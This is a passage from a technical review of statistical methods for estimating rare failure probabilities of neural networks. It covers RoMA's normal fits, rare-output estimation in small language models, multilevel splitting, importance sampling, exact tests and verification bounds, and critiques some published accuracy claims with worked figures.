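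Levy and Perl later described the comparison too favourably. They cite the ACAS Xu networks as small enough for exact calculation, but Exact Count finished on none of the five. They also write that RoMA's estimates differed from the exact ones by less than 1%. The largest difference was 1.00 percentage point, and the relative error could be much larger. On the network with a true failure probability of 10.60%, RoMA estimated 9.64%, which is 9% too low.

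### Typing errors in film reviews

Levy and colleagues also compared estimated and exact averages for the typing errors, where BERT's scores failed the normality test even after the Box–Cox transformation. They still calculated average robustness scores from the 500 sampled sentences, then ran every possible single-letter replacement in all 1,821 sentences to get the exact averages.

| Version of BERT | Estimate from 500 sentences | Exact score for 1,821 sentences | Error in percentage points |
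|---|---|---|---|
| Best version saved during training | 94.44% | 94.61% | −0.17 |
| Last version | 93.94% | 93.84% | +0.10 |

Levy and colleagues suggest that RoMA's results may be informative even when the scores are not normal. Levy and Perl go further, citing the result as evidence that the method can be highly accurate in such cases. Both conclusions depend on the estimates having come from normal fits, which is doubtful.

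RoMA's published algorithm returns a failure notice instead of a robustness score when the transformed confidence scores fail the normality test, so it can't have produced these estimates without a change. In their word-replacement experiment on the same models, Levy and colleagues measure robustness by direct counting, as the percentage of variants that keep a confidence score above 0.50 for the correct label. If they used the same definition for typing errors, they compared a count of some of the variants with a count of all of them and did not use a normal curve.

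The small errors also suggest that the estimates came from counting. In the earlier example with two clusters of scores, a normal fit gave a failure probability of 0.7% when the true probability was 10%. If many sentences had scores clustered like this, fits to the raw scores would probably have missed the average by several percentage points, not one or two tenths of a point.

The errors may instead have cancelled out. If a fit gave a failure probability of 2% for half the sentences and 8% for the other half, and the true probability was 5% for all of them, the average would be right even though every estimate was wrong. Levy and colleagues report only averages, so their results don't show how accurate the estimates for individual sentences were. A tester who needs the failure probability of one input can't rely on errors cancelling.

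The choice of sentences adds a further error, because the sample included only 500 of the 1,821. If the sentences' true robustness scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, this sampling alone would give the average a standard error of about 0.4 points. The observed errors were smaller than that, so the choice of sentences could easily hide differences between methods of scoring each sentence.

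The estimates ranked the two versions correctly. The exact difference between them was 0.77 points, and the estimated difference was 0.50 points. Levy and colleagues conclude that RoMA may help testers choose between models even when confidence scores are not normally distributed. This is reasonable for common failures like these, but counting the failures would serve the same purpose.

### Rare outputs of language models

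Testing a fit on truly rare events requires measuring their probabilities first, which takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) did this for three small transformers with one, two and four layers. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most language models. Each model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score called a logit for each of the 48,262 tokens that could come next. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit as the output.

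They drew random inputs from eight distributions, including strings of hexadecimal digits, English words and fragments of Python code. For each combination of distribution and model, they ran the model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) and recorded how often the model output each token. They then picked 256 target tokens per combination with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, or all such tokens in the two of the 24 combinations that had fewer than 256. Each estimation method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. Even a token with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would appear only 0.66 times on average within that budget, so direct counting would usually give zero.

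RoMA perturbs one input slightly, while Wu and Hilton drew a completely new input each time. The argument that logits should be nearly normal because many small changes add up doesn't apply to such large changes, so their results can't show how large RoMA's errors are on images. But both problems involve estimating the probability of a rare event, in which one logit overtakes all the others, from a sample that contains few or no examples of it.

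Their simplest method, Gaussian Logit Difference, is a normal fit. For each sampled input, it records the target token's logit minus the highest logit. It then calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these differences. The z-score is −μ/σ, since the target token comes out when the difference reaches zero. Instead of reading the probability off the normal curve directly, Wu and Hilton used the formula

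estimate = exp(−(aμ/(σ + k))² + b) + c.

With a = 1/√2 and the other constants at zero, this equals e^(−z²/2), which has the shape of the normal curve and falls off at nearly the same rate as the curve's tail area. The constant a stretches or compresses the z-score, b multiplies all the estimates by the same factor, c sets a lower limit, and k prevents division by zero. Wu and Hilton chose the four constants for each model and distribution to fit the measured probabilities as closely as possible. They scored each token using constants fitted to the other tokens. A tester who doesn't know the true probabilities can't tune a normal fit this way, so the experiment gave the method an unrealistic advantage.

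Quadratic Logit Decomposition also extrapolates from the sample but doesn't assume a normal distribution. It uses the model's last activations, a list of 512 numbers from which the model computes all the logits. The method has four steps:

1. Record the activations for 65,536 random inputs and rescale them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
2. Find the shortest vector of rescaled activations that makes the model output the target token.
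3. Split each recorded vector into a part along that direction and a remainder.
4. Combine every part with every remainder and calculate the share of combinations that produce the target token.

This gives about 4.3 billion artificial samples from 65,536 real ones, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The method works only if the two parts are independent, but step 1 guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. When Wu and Hilton ran the method with many more samples, its accuracy leveled off below that of importance sampling. They attribute the remaining error to the assumption of independence.

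To score the methods, they used a loss function based on the Itakura–Saito divergence. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of p to q, so an error by a factor of ten gives the same loss at 10⁻⁶ as at 10⁻⁹. The loss is larger for underestimates than for overestimates, at 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

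As a baseline, Wu and Hilton guessed the same probability for every target token, choosing the constant that gave the lowest loss. They also measured the squared error of the logarithms, which can be converted into a typical factor by which the estimates were off. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions, with that factor in brackets.

| Model | Constant guess | Gaussian Logit Difference | Quadratic Logit Decomposition |
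|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 (13) | 2.36 (11) | 1.70 (7) |
| 2 layers | 2.59 (14) | 2.50 (12) | 2.09 (9) |
| 4 layers | 2.62 (14) | 2.48 (12) | 2.16 (9) |

The normal fit reduced the loss by only 3% to 5% compared with the constant guess, and it did slightly worse than the guess in two of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. Importance sampling did best, and the better of its two versions had a loss 36% to 45% lower than the constant guess.

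Neither random error in the normal fit nor error in the measured probabilities can explain the fit's poor result. For a z-score of about 5 and 65,536 samples, the earlier formula for the precision of a normal fit gives a random error of about 7% in the estimated probability, but the estimates were typically off by a factor of 11 or 12. The measured probabilities have a standard error of 48% at 10⁻⁹, where a token appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs, and 5% at 10⁻⁷.

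Tuning the four constants could have corrected most of the error if the true tail had differed from the normal one in the same way for every token. The method still did badly, so the error must have varied from token to token. The z-score contained little information about which of the rare tokens were rarer. A tester therefore couldn't fix such a fit by calibrating it on a few known cases and applying the same correction to the rest.

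Quadratic Logit Decomposition was probably somewhat better than these figures suggest. Wu and Hilton noticed small errors in the code that finds the shortest vector, but didn't expect them to affect the results. Parulekar and Liu corrected an error in the same code in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) and found that the method improved.

### Normal and heavier-tailed models of activations

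Parulekar and Liu used Wu and Hilton's models, input distributions and measured probabilities to test a form of multilevel splitting that they call GA-AMLS. The method starts from recorded activations and moves them step by step toward values that produce the target token. Keeping these moves realistic requires a model of how the activations are distributed. The test can therefore show what happens when a normal distribution replaces a heavier-tailed one and the rest of the method stays the same.

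Parulekar and Liu's default is the Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has heavier tails. As a parameter called the degrees of freedom increases, extreme results become less common and the distribution approaches a normal one. They set this parameter to five and applied the distribution to each of the 512 rescaled activations separately.

In pairs of tuning settings that differed only in the choice of model, the normal model had a median loss 5.12 times that of the Student-t model. This is a ratio of losses, so it doesn't mean that the normal model's estimates were five times further from the truth. The tokens used for tuning had probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, so the normal model was already clearly worse for events more common than those in the main test.

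A smaller experiment on rarer tokens shows how large the errors can become. Parulekar and Liu took twelve difficult target tokens from each of three input distributions, ran the two-layer model and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. The results for the hexadecimal strings depended strongly on the tails:

| Model of the activations | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
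|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Normal | 92% |

The 92% figure represents eleven of the twelve tokens. For English words and Python code, the choice of model made little difference. The normal model can therefore be adequate for one set of inputs and badly wrong for another on the same network. The large errors counted here were all underestimates, which are the dangerous kind in a safety assessment.

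Parulekar and Liu also looked for other causes of the large underestimates that remained with the Student-t model. If the method had moved the activations too slowly to explore each level, successive values would have stayed strongly correlated. In the runs they examined, the correlation faded within about 9 to 13 steps, out of 900 per level. Replacing the separate Student-t distributions with a joint one, in which several activations tend to be extreme at once, reduced the share of large underestimates for hexadecimal strings from 8% to zero. They conclude that the tails of the model, including how extremes occur together, are the more likely cause.

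Part of the improvement may come from the Student-t models' greater width rather than their heavier tails. In the published algorithm, every Student-t distribution has a scale of 1, which gives a variance of 5/3 at five degrees of freedom and 3 at three. The rescaled activations have a variance of 1. If the normal model also had a variance of 1, the Student-t models were wider as well as heavier-tailed. Comparing distributions with equal variance would separate the two effects.

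This normal model describes the activations, whereas RoMA's describes the runner-up score. A combination of many activations can be closer to normal than any one of them, so the result doesn't prove that a normal fit to scores would fail as badly. It does show that changing only the assumption about tails can alter an estimate by a factor of 1,000.

### Correcting the normal curve with higher moments

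Another approach is to keep the normal distribution and add corrections to it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) do this for simple networks with random, untrained weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (This is a different Wu, but Hilton also worked on this paper.) Their method describes a distribution by its cumulants, which are numbers closely related to its moments. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance, the third measures asymmetry, and the fourth measures how heavy the tails are. For a normal distribution, every cumulant from the third onward is zero, so these higher cumulants measure departures from normality.

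The method, cumulant propagation, calculates the cumulants one layer at a time and doesn't run any sampled inputs through the network:

1. Start with normally distributed inputs, whose cumulants are known exactly.
2. At each matrix of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the terms.
3. At each activation function, such as ReLU, approximate the function by a series of polynomials and use the series to update the cumulants.
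4. Repeat until the last layer.

The tester chooses the highest order of cumulant to track. Tracking the first two cumulants is equivalent to treating the values in each layer as jointly normal. Tracking the third also accounts for asymmetry, including asymmetry that involves several units at once.

To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues asked how often a unit in the last layer of a network receives an input above 3. The networks had 256 units per layer and four hidden layers. They compared third-order cumulant propagation with methods, including a normal fit, that used 5,695 random samples and a similar amount of computation.

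Direct counting is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below one in 5,695. The normal fit did better than guessing zero in that range. Adding the third cumulant, estimated from the same samples, did better still, and calculating the cumulants from the weights (cumulant propagation) did best. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% at probabilities around two in a million, and it remained the most accurate method down to about two in 100 million. At small enough probabilities, none of the methods was significantly better than guessing zero.

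Wu and colleagues also found that most of the normal fit's error came from leaving out the third and higher cumulants. When they replaced the sampled means and variances with ones calculated by cumulant propagation, the fit performed about the same, so more samples would have helped little.

This is strong evidence about the normal curve because the curve should fit well in this setting. In a wide network with random weights, each unit adds up many contributions of similar size, so its input should be close to normal. Even so, the small remaining asymmetry was the main source of error in the tail. In trained networks, inputs are not guaranteed to be close to normal, and cumulant propagation is not guaranteed to be accurate. Wu and colleagues expect that the method would have to account for the structure that weights acquire during training.

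A formula shows how a little asymmetry can matter so much. If a quantity has skewness g, the simplest correction to the normal estimate of the probability beyond a z-score of z is

probability ≈ 1 − Φ(z) + g(z² − 1)φ(z)/6,

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. The factor z² − 1 makes the correction grow relative to the normal tail as z increases. The table applies the formula to the slightly curved logit difference from the earlier example, which has a skewness of only 0.12, with thresholds four, five and six units above the mean.

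| Distance of threshold from mean | True probability | Normal fit | With correction for skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

At a distance of 4, the correction removes most of the error. At 6, the corrected estimate is about five times too low, compared with 28 times for the plain normal fit, because cumulants beyond those in the correction begin to matter. The formula can also give impossible values. If the curvature has the opposite sign, the skewness is −0.12 and the corrected probability at a distance of 4 is negative.

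A tester without access to the weights could estimate the skewness from the sampled scores, but the result would be imprecise. With 1,000 copies, the standard error of the skewness is about 0.08. At a z-score of 4, an error of that size shifts the corrected estimate by about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, almost as much as the normal estimate itself. The correction is therefore more useful as a warning than as a way to refine the estimate. If a plausible value of the skewness changes the estimate by a factor of several, the sample is too small or the threshold too far from the mean for a normal fit.

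### Why accuracy at common failure rates doesn't carry over

Levy and Perl treat RoMA's agreement with Exact Count as confirmation that RoMA is accurate enough for safety-critical systems. But their limit for the braking camera is 10⁻⁹, and the lowest known failure rate in either of RoMA's comparisons was 5.4%. That rate was for typing errors, and RoMA's estimates for those may have come from counting. An error of one percentage point is small beside a failure probability of 50%, but it is ten million times as large as 10⁻⁹.

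Two distributions can agree closely near the middle but differ greatly in the tail. The table compares a normal distribution with a Student-t distribution that has five degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation.

| z-score of the threshold | Failure probability, normal | Failure probability, Student-t | Student-t divided by normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 13% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.5% | 1.1 |
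| 3 | 0.13% | 0.59% | 4 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 56 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,300 |
| 6 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 290,000 |

If the scores followed the Student-t distribution, the normal fit would give an almost perfect estimate of the probability of exceeding a threshold two standard deviations above the mean. At six standard deviations, its estimate would be too low by a factor of 290,000. The Anderson–Darling test would usually reject a sample of 1,000 scores from this distribution, so RoMA would probably detect the problem. It would be much less likely to detect a departure from normality that occurs only beyond the sampled scores.

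Testing RoMA itself on rare failures would be feasible, but no one appears to have published such a test. A tester could pick images with a failure probability near one in 100,000, measure each image's probability with ten million copies, and compare the results with RoMA's estimates from 1,000 copies. Ten million copies would contain about 100 failures, enough to measure the probability to within roughly 10%. Levy and Katz processed that many copies in 37 minutes, so measuring 100 images would take less than three days. The comparison would show how well the fitted curves extrapolate from 1,000 copies to failures that would appear in only about one such sample in 100. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ would still extend the curve four orders of magnitude beyond the measured probabilities.

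## Estimating without assuming normal scores

When scores fail the normality test, or the failure threshold lies far beyond the highest sampled score, a tester can estimate robustness without fitting a normal curve. The safest alternative is to count failures among random samples, if the network runs fast enough. For rarer failures, multilevel splitting and importance sampling steer the samples toward failing inputs, and probabilistic verification calculates bounds from the network's weights. These methods work with any score distribution, but they have their own assumptions.

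### Counting with an exact test

Counting failures can bound smaller failure probabilities than is often assumed. Testing three million copies of one image takes about 11 minutes at the speed Levy and Katz reported. If none of them fails, the failure probability is below one in a million at 95% confidence.

Often a few copies do fail, and the tester then needs to know whether the count is still low enough. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, use an exact binomial test for this:

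1. Choose the highest tolerable failure probability κ, an error rate α and a number of copies n.
2. Run the network on n perturbed copies and count the failures, k.
3. Calculate the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure probability were exactly κ.
4. If the result is α or less, conclude that the failure probability is below κ. Otherwise draw no conclusion.

Step 3 uses the same binomial formula as the Clopper–Pearson bound, so the test is valid at any sample size. It assumes only that the copies are independent draws from the noise distribution of interest.

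The number of copies determines how often a good network passes. Suppose κ is one in 1,000 and α is 5%. A tester who draws 2,995 copies cannot allow any failures, so a network with a true failure probability of one in 10,000 passes only 74% of the time. With 6,300 copies, the test allows two failures, and the same network passes 97% of the time. A network with a failure probability of one in 2,000 is closer to the limit, so it needs about 32,000 copies to pass 95% of the time.

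Mu and Lim set both κ and α to 10% in their experiments, and 22 copies without a failure are enough to pass at those settings. The results therefore provide little evidence about rare failures, although the test works the same way at any κ.

The tester must fix n in advance. If the tester instead checks the count after about 3,000, 4,700, 6,300 and 7,800 copies and stops at the first pass, a network exactly at the limit of one in 1,000 will pass 11% of the time instead of 5%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the planned checks. Each of the four then gets 1.25%, and the first check needs a clean run of about 4,400 copies instead of 3,000. The adaptive version of Hoeffding's inequality in *PRoA* allows checks at any time but needs more copies.

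### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. Suppose a tenth of the copies exceed a first score level, a tenth of those exceed a second level, and so on for six levels, the last of which is the failure threshold. The failure probability is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶.

A few thousand copies are enough to estimate each factor of 0.1. The difficulty is obtaining copies that already exceed a high level. Webb and colleagues obtain them by making small changes to copies that have got that far:

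1. Draw N perturbed copies and calculate each one's score, which is the highest other logit minus the original label's logit.
2. Set the level at the score that the top tenth of the copies reach, or at zero if that score is above zero.
3. Record the share of copies at or above the level. Discard the rest and duplicate the survivors at random until there are N copies again.
4. Give each copy a long series of small random moves, and undo any move that takes it outside the radius ε or below the level.
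5. Return to step 2. Once the level has reached zero, stop and multiply the recorded shares.

The result depends only on the ranking of the scores. Replacing the logit difference with any increasing function of it would leave the same copies above each level, so skew from softmax has no effect. To estimate RoMA's failure probability, a tester can use the runner-up score minus δ as the score in step 1. If the computer has rounded the raw scores, they may contain ties, and their log-odds work better.

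Step 4 takes most of the computation. Webb and colleagues typically used 10,000 copies and 1,000 moves per copy, so every round of moves takes 10 million runs of the network. The table compares the total number of runs with the number needed for direct counting at the same precision. The figures for splitting are somewhat optimistic because they are calculated as if the moves produced independent copies.

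| Failure probability | Levels | Runs for splitting | Relative standard error | Runs for counting at the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3 | 20 million | 5% | 370,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 50 million | 7% | 185 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9 | 80 million | 9% | 120 billion |

With these settings, counting is cheaper for failures more common than about one in a million, and splitting quickly becomes cheaper for rarer ones.

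Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had already settled 500 properties of this network and found failing inputs for 172. Splitting found failing inputs for all 172 and returned a failure probability of zero for the other 328. Direct counting with 10 billion samples missed eight of the 172. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for counting.

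They also tested image classifiers with up to about two million parameters. The estimates agreed with direct counting wherever failures were common enough to count. The method needed more moves per copy for images with more pixel values and for rarer failures.

If a network has no failing inputs, the level would keep rising forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop and return zero when the running estimate falls below a preset minimum, which was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment. This zero is a statistical result and doesn't prove that the network never fails.

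The main weakness is step 4, because small moves from ordinary copies may never reach an isolated failing region. In the earlier example, noise hits a small failing region once in 10,000 attempts, so an initial sample of 10,000 copies often misses it. This would hardly matter if the moves mixed the copies perfectly. Discarding nine tenths of the ordinary copies would raise the region's share to one in 1,000, so the next set of 10,000 would contain about ten copies from it. But if the moves never reach the region, splitting would give an estimate near 10⁻⁹, as the normal fit did, when the true value is 10⁻⁴.

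The tester can check for poor mixing by increasing the number of moves and seeing whether the estimate changes. The tester can also compare splitting with direct counting at a larger radius, where failures are common, although the network may behave differently at the smaller radius.

### Splitting with a limit on false approvals

A safety assessment often needs a yes-or-no answer with a known error rate. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) describes a method that provides one. Each round discards only the copy with the lowest score and replaces it with a duplicate of another copy, which is then moved at random. The discarded copy's score becomes the new level. With N copies, each round multiplies the estimated failure probability by 1 − 1/N, so with two copies the estimate halves each round.

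If the moves work perfectly, the number of completed rounds before the level passes the failure threshold follows a Poisson distribution with mean −N ln p, where p is the failure probability. This is true for any N, even two. The tester can therefore choose a limit for p and calculate how many rounds to require so that a network with p at or above the limit would rarely survive them all.

For a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ and two copies, a network exactly at the limit lasts about 46 rounds on average. Requiring 64 rounds keeps the chance of wrongly approving it below 1%. At 40 moves per round, the whole test takes about 2,600 runs of the network. For the same confidence, direct counting would need 46 billion copies without a failure.

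Because the sample is small, many networks fail the test even though their failure probability is below the limit of 10⁻¹⁰. With two copies, a network needs a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁷ to pass 95% of the time. With 20 copies, 10⁻¹² is enough, but the test then requires 512 rounds, or about 20,000 runs.

The error rate holds only if every replacement is an independent draw from the perturbations that score above the current level. Tit and colleagues prove that the error from imperfect moves shrinks exponentially as the number of moves grows, but they don't show how many moves a particular network needs. They used 20 or 40, far fewer than the 1,000 in the earlier splitting experiments.

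One result from Tit and colleagues suggests that 40 moves were sometimes too few. They tested 225 combinations of network and safety requirement from ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, with a limit of 10⁻⁵⁰. A formal verification tool settled 219 of them, and the splitting test agreed with it on 210. In the other nine, splitting approved a network that the verification tool had not certified. Tit and colleagues conclude that the limit was too high, meaning that the failing regions were smaller than 10⁻⁵⁰. But these networks have only five inputs, so a region that small would span on average a ten-billionth of each input's range. It seems more likely that the moving copies missed some larger failing regions. All ten repetitions gave the same decisions, so repeating the test would not have exposed the problem.

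The method runs on large networks. For MobileNet and ResNet50, two standard classifiers of ImageNet photographs, it needed about 1,000 to 1,500 runs per image to test a limit of 10⁻¹⁵. It approved between 50% and 81% of the images, depending on the network and the radius. These approvals could not be checked by counting failures directly, because that would take too many runs.

Tit, Furon and Rousset, in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, later proposed an estimator that also uses the network's gradients, which show how each input value affects the score. Deep-learning software computes gradients automatically, but a tester who sees only the network's output can't obtain them.

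### Splitting in a language model's activations

Random moves are harder to make in text. Replacing one word can change a score abruptly, and there is no smaller change to try. GA-AMLS, the method of Parulekar and Liu, therefore moves the model's last activations, which are ordinary numbers, instead of the words. It estimates how often random inputs make the model output a chosen token:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs, record the last activations and rescale them.
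2. Choose a distribution to represent the rescaled activations. The default is a separate Student-t distribution for each one.
3. Start with 2,000 recorded sets of activations. Score each by the target token's logit minus the highest other logit.
4. Keep the top 40%, duplicate them back to 2,000 and give each one 900 moves. The moves tend toward activations that are common under the chosen distribution, and the method rejects any that fall below the current level.
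5. Repeat until the target token has the highest logit, then multiply the shares.

If 40% of samples survive each level, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes about 15 levels and 27 million moves. Each move only requires computing the logits from the model's last activations, but a single estimate for the two-layer model still took 408 seconds. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which recombines parts of recorded activations, took 1.3 seconds.

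The extra computation reduced bias but did not always improve the estimates. Parulekar and Liu used a loss function that penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally. GA-AMLS had an average loss of 17 on the one-layer model, compared with 67 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The two methods were nearly tied on the two-layer model, at 51 and 54. Without the tokens whose true probabilities were least certain, GA-AMLS no longer did better on every model.

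Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better under losses that penalize underestimates more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. A tester who wants to avoid approving an unsafe model may prefer overestimates if they can tolerate false alarms.

Repeated runs of GA-AMLS typically agreed within about 25%, but the errors varied far more from token to token. Run-to-run differences accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the logarithm of the error. Close agreement between runs therefore does not mean that an estimate is accurate. The main suspected cause of the errors is the distribution chosen in step 2, whose tails strongly affected the estimates for hexadecimal strings. The method can also reach activations that no real input would produce. Parulekar and Liu recommend it for diagnosis, not certification.

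### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws copies from a different distribution, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change afterwards. If π is the density of the original noise and q is the density of the new one, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) π(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if the i-th copy fails and 0 if it passes. The ratio π/q is the copy's weight. A failure that is 1,000 times more common under q than under π counts as a thousandth of a failure.

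Consider a network whose logit difference is normal with mean −4 and standard deviation 1, so that it fails on about one in 32,000 copies. If the tester shifts the noise so that the mean becomes 0, half the copies fail, and a failing copy with logit difference D has weight e^(−4D − 8). An estimate from 1,000 shifted copies has a standard error of 6.7%. Counting failures without the shift would take seven million copies to reach the same precision. The example uses a normal distribution only to make the calculation easy, and the formula is correct for scores of any shape.

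Finding a good q is much harder with thousands of pixel values. If the tester increases the standard deviation of normal noise by 10% on all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 8.2. Weights then commonly differ by factors of thousands, so a handful of copies determine the estimate. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling because it scales poorly with the number of input dimensions.

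Shifting the noise in one direction keeps the weights from becoming too large if most failures lie in that direction. Failures in other directions rarely appear in the sample but have very large weights when they do. A run that misses them gives an estimate that is too low but looks precise.

The effective sample size helps detect heavy weights. It is the square of the sum of the failing copies' weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If 1,000 copies fail but one of them carries half the total weight, the effective size is at most 4. A high value doesn't rule out a missed region of failures, since the formula uses only the failures in the sample.

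If no sampled copy fails, the estimate is zero. The rule of three then gives no bound on the original failure probability, because the copies were not drawn from the original distribution. Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest language-model outputs.

Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison after they adjusted every method's estimates using the known probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. The adjustment also replaced zeros with small positive numbers. Without it, the two versions of importance sampling had average losses of 225 and 456 on the one-layer model, far worse than the 67 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition.

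According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues (2026) alter a language model's activations instead of searching for inputs. This makes harmful answers more common, and the answers are then reweighted to estimate how often the original model would give harmful ones. The method needs far fewer samples than counting harmful answers directly, but it measures the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, not the chance of a failure over random inputs.

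### The Lipschitz objection

The formula above does not require a Lipschitz-continuous network, though Levy and Katz object that importance-sampling methods typically do. It requires q to be positive wherever the network can fail under the original noise, and it would give a correct average even if the network's output were discontinuous.

The objection doesn't apply to multilevel splitting either. Webb and colleagues state that their method doesn't require Lipschitz continuity, and Tit and colleagues treat the network as a black box. Abrupt changes can make it harder for copies to move from one level to the next, which can make a run less accurate but doesn't invalidate the method.

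CLEVER, the robustness score based on slopes, depends on Lipschitz continuity. An ordinary ReLU classifier always has this property because it consists of finitely many linear pieces with finite slopes. The practical problem is that the steepest slope may be very large and hard to find.

### Calculating bounds from the weights

Probabilistic verification aims to prove that a failure probability is below a limit. It needs the network's weights, and so far it works only on fairly small networks. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, describe a method for ReLU networks under random noise:

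1. Find two linear functions of the input that enclose the network's output from below and above.
2. Calculate how often each function indicates a correct answer. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the network is right.
3. Stop if the bounds settle the question.
4. Otherwise, pick a ReLU unit that is active for some perturbations and inactive for others. Treat the two cases separately, add up their bounds and return to step 3.

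In each case in step 4, the chosen unit is exactly linear, so the enclosing functions fit more tightly. Exact Count instead divides up the input region, which quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. If the tester chooses normal noise, the linear functions in step 2 are also normally distributed, whatever the distribution of the scores.

Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method always reaches the right answer eventually. Two versions of it differ in how they choose the next unit to split. With a limit of two minutes per question, they gave the following results on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

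| Network | Questions settled, layer-by-layer version | Questions settled, version with extra heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers of 256 units | 100% | 100% |
| Fully connected, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 units | 100% | 83% |
| Convolutional, 2 hidden layers of 32 channels | 93% | 97% |
| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers of 32 channels | 13% | 33% |

The older approach of dividing up the input region is still useful. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, a 2025 tool by Boetius and colleagues that uses this approach settled 92% of the questions, while the better version of BaB-prob settled 48%.

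These experiments tested whether the network was right at least 95% of the time, so the failure limit was 5%. Counting can show this at 99.99% confidence with 180 copies if none of them fails. Calculating the probabilities in step 2 exactly took too long with many inputs, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated them by random sampling. The published results therefore carry a statistical confidence level instead of a proof, and extending them to a limit of 10⁻⁹ would require too many samples, as it would with counting. The approach could become valuable for rare failures if someone found a fast way to calculate the probabilities exactly.

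### Fitting a different distribution

A tester can also keep the idea of extrapolation but fit only the upper tail. Extreme-value theory suggests a standard shape for this, the generalized Pareto distribution. The tester chooses a level u that a few percent of the scores exceed and fits the curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. The probability of exceeding a higher threshold t is then

P(score > t) ≈ P(score > u) × (1 + ξ(t − u)/β)^(−1/ξ),

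where β sets the scale and ξ sets the heaviness of the tail. For ξ = 0, the second factor becomes e^(−(t − u)/β). Unlike a normal fit, this one gives no weight to the shape of the scores in the middle.

The result depends heavily on ξ. Suppose 500 of 10,000 copies have log-odds above u, β is 0.4, and the failure threshold is 4 above u.

| ξ | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
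| 0 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

With 500 values above u, the standard error of ξ is about 0.045, so the data would hardly distinguish between these rows. The spread of estimates across the rows reflects the uncertainty from using 10,000 copies better than the narrow interval around a normal fit does. The tail fit also assumes that the shape just above u continues to the threshold, so it misses an isolated failing region for the same reason as every other fit to the same sample.

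CLEVER, from 2018, was an early use of extreme-value theory for robustness, but it estimates a distance instead of a probability. It fits a curve to the sampled slopes, takes the curve's upper limit as the steepest slope nearby, and divides the original label's lead by that slope. If the lead is 4 and the steepest slope is 2, no change smaller than 2 can alter the answer.

The score is too high if the samples miss a steep region. In this example, a band only 0.05 wide with a slope of 80 would erase the lead. CLEVER is supposed to give a lower limit on the size of the smallest harmful change, but Webb and colleagues, citing criticism by Ian Goodfellow (2018), note that this limit was often higher than the size of a known harmful change. CLEVER can therefore overestimate robustness, which makes it a poor basis for a safety claim.

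Extreme-value methods are still used for language models. According to Parulekar and Liu, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a given behaviour, then extrapolate to the much larger number of prompts in real use. Their method forecasts the worst prompts in a population, while a RoMA-style estimate concerns perturbations of one input.

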